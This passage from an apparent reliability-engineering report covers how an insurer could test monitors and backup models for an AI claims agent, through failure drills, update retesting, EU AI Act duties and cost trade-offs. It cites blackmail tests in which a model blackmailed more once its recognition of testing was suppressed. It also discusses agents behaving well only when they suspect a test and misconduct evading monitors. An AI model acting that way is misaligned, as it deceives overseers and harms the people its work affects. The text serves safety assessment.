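| Tells the agent to break a rule without being noticed | Whether the monitor can catch deliberate misconduct | Honest mistakes; the agent may also refuse |
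| Puts a false statement in the agent's notes | Whether the replacement inherits the error | Faults that leave no written trace |
| Shuts down a login service | Whether the replacement can start without it | Slow or partial outages |

The tester should time each stage. Suppose the insurer's payments go out ten minutes after the agent approves them, and the tester plants 60 bad approvals.

| Stage | Typical time | Slowest time |
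|---|---|---|
| From the bad approval to the alarm | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
| From the alarm to blocking the payment | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| From the block to a working replacement | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

The first two stages have to finish within ten minutes, and their slowest times add up to four and a half minutes. The last stage can take longer because a delay there keeps the customer waiting but doesn't release the payment.

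Suppose, though, that the monitor missed nine of the 60 approvals. In the other 51 drills, the payment was always blocked in time, which shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of alarms would lead to a late block. This bound does not apply to failures that raise no alarm. The assessor also should not use 51/60 as the monitor's catch rate, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

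ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones with unproven software, distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. A system therefore passes a drill only if the alarm goes off at the threshold and the recovery keeps the system inside the limit.

The insurer should run some drills at busy times and without warning the staff. A replacement that starts in two minutes on a quiet morning may take much longer when hundreds of claims arrive at once.

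### When a model recognises the test

All these numbers hold only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in real work. In the blackmail tests by Lynch and colleagues, 60 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blackmail would have put the upper limit on its blackmail rate at 5%, but the rate was about 7% once researchers suppressed its signs of recognising a test. Suppressing those signs may have changed the model in other ways, so its rate in real use may not be 7%.

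Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of the trials and always behaves well when it does. Then only 600 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. The assessor can't easily correct for this, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

Paired tests can mislead in two ways. If both models recognise the same cases as artificial, the test will hide misbehaviour that they share. If only the replacement recognises them, it will look like an excellent backup, even though it might misbehave in the same way as the primary in real use.

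Real jobs make better tests than invented scenarios. The insurer can copy incoming claims, remove personal details and have the replacement process them in a copy of the payment system. This takes little extra work because the primary is already handling the same claims, and it lets the insurer continuously compare the two models' results. The simulation has to be realistic, because the replacement could detect the test if the payment system never returns an error or a customer answers instantly.

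Whether the model recognises a test matters less for honest mistakes, since a model that can't read a form won't read it any better when it knows it is being tested. The assessor can therefore trust the results for wrong settlements more than a finding that the agent never deliberately breaks a rule.

### Testing again after an update

Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability figure applies only to the version that engineers tested, on the same hardware and for the same kind of use. After any change, engineers have to start testing again unless someone can show why the old results still apply.

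AI models change often. If the insurer's primary, monitor and replacement are each updated every two months, the arrangement changes 18 times a year. A record of good updates is weak evidence that the next one is safe. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for development methods in which n successes in n attempts give the next attempt an expected chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to updates, ten good ones in a row give the next an expected chance of 11/12, or about 92%.

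ASTM's design is partly meant to let engineers upgrade the unproven primary with little extra certification work, because safety depends on the monitor and the recovery function. That works if the monitor checks something like the distance to the ground, but if the monitor is a classifier, engineers have to measure its catch rate again for each new primary.

A practical compromise is to run a short test of the known failures and a few drills after every update, and to repeat the full paired test whenever the primary changes or the short test gives a worse result than before. The insurer should also record the exact version of each model and ask the suppliers to announce changes. Otherwise, a supplier could update a model without the insurer knowing that the test results are out of date.

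### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may achieve robustness through technical solutions that "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't require a second model or limit how often a backup may fail. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely, so a safe stop may be enough.

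In July 2026 the European Union postponed these rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. Most systems in use before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A new primary model might count as such a change.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management.

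Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends data copies, recovery tools and data centres in different places. It also recommends an automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert within a safe time. These measures protect against lost data, power cuts and inattentive staff, but a copy of the model in another city will make the same mistakes as the original.

ASTM's standard is stricter about the replacement. It requires enough evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to satisfy the aircraft's safety assessment. That evidence would be hard to produce for a second language model, but a simple controller or a trained person could meet the requirement. The standard also treats a condition as covered only if both the monitor and the recovery function work in it. If the monitor works in 95% of conditions and the recovery function in 90%, the protection could cover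 as little as 85%.

IEC 61508 also requires an allowance for failures with a common cause. For hardware, engineers often use a beta factor, the share of one channel's failures that they assume will disable the other channel too. The standard's method gives values from about 0.5% to 10%. With a beta of 5%, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together about once in 20,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

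For two equally reliable systems, beta plays the same role as the conditional failure rate. That rate was 30% in the insurer's test, and similar or higher for many pairs of models in published studies. Using a hardware beta for two language models would therefore be far too optimistic.

Regulators also disagree about the value of diversity. Daniels and Tudor report that Europe's aviation regulator won't accept careful development alone as protection against a single mistake that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls, and that its US counterpart disagrees.

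### A worked verdict

Suppose that in the insurer's test of 6,000 claims, the monitor caught 48 of the primary's 60 failures and raised 119 false alarms, and the replacement failed on 12 of the 48 and three of the 119. With the fallback in place, the system would settle 27 claims wrongly, including 12 that the monitor missed and 15 that the replacement got wrong.

The fallback costs $120,000 a year, mostly for testing and upkeep. For the same money, the insurer could buy a stronger primary model that costs $1.20 more per claim. That option deserves a fair test, since one strong model has sometimes performed as well as a group of models. Suppose the stronger model fails on 30 of the same claims. If the insurer also bought the fallback, the monitor would catch 18 of those failures, the replacement would fail on nine of them, and three good settlements would again be spoiled.

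| Arrangement | Wrong in 6,000 | Wrong per year | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present primary alone | 60 | 1,000 | None |
| Present primary with the fallback | 27 | 450 | $120,000 |
| Stronger primary alone | 30 | 500 | $120,000 |
| Stronger primary with the fallback | 24 | 400 | $240,000 |

If the insurer had assumed independent failures, it would have expected about 15 wrong settlements with the fallback, instead of 27. The fallback still clearly helps. It corrected 36 wrong settlements and made three correct ones wrong. Allowing for chance, it would prevent between 350 and 750 wrong settlements a year.

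The fallback costs about $220 for each wrong settlement it prevents, and the stronger primary about $240. The difference between 27 and 30 could easily be luck. If a wrong settlement costs $400 to put right, the insurer should buy one or the other but not both, because adding the fallback to the stronger primary would prevent only another 100 wrong settlements, at $1,200 each.

The choice between them could depend on what happens after a bad update. Suppose an update makes the primary fail on 20% of claims and the supplier needs five days to fix it. Of the roughly 1,370 claims that would arrive in that time, the primary would get about 274 wrong. The replacement would get about 27 wrong, if it has the capacity to take them all. This favours the fallback, unless the supplier still offers the previous version of the primary, which could do the same job for less money.

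The test provides much weaker evidence about leaks of medical records. Neither model sent a record to the wrong person, but 6,000 claims without a leak show only that the leak rate is below 1 in 2,000, which could still mean 50 leaks a year. If the insurer's limit is 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 claims without a leak, and even those might not reveal deliberate misconduct by a model that recognises the test. A short program that lets the agent send records only to the address on the policy would cost less than the larger test and protect the records better.

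The assessor could therefore approve the fallback for wrong settlements, but only for these versions of the three models, and refuse to let the agent send medical records until that program is in place.
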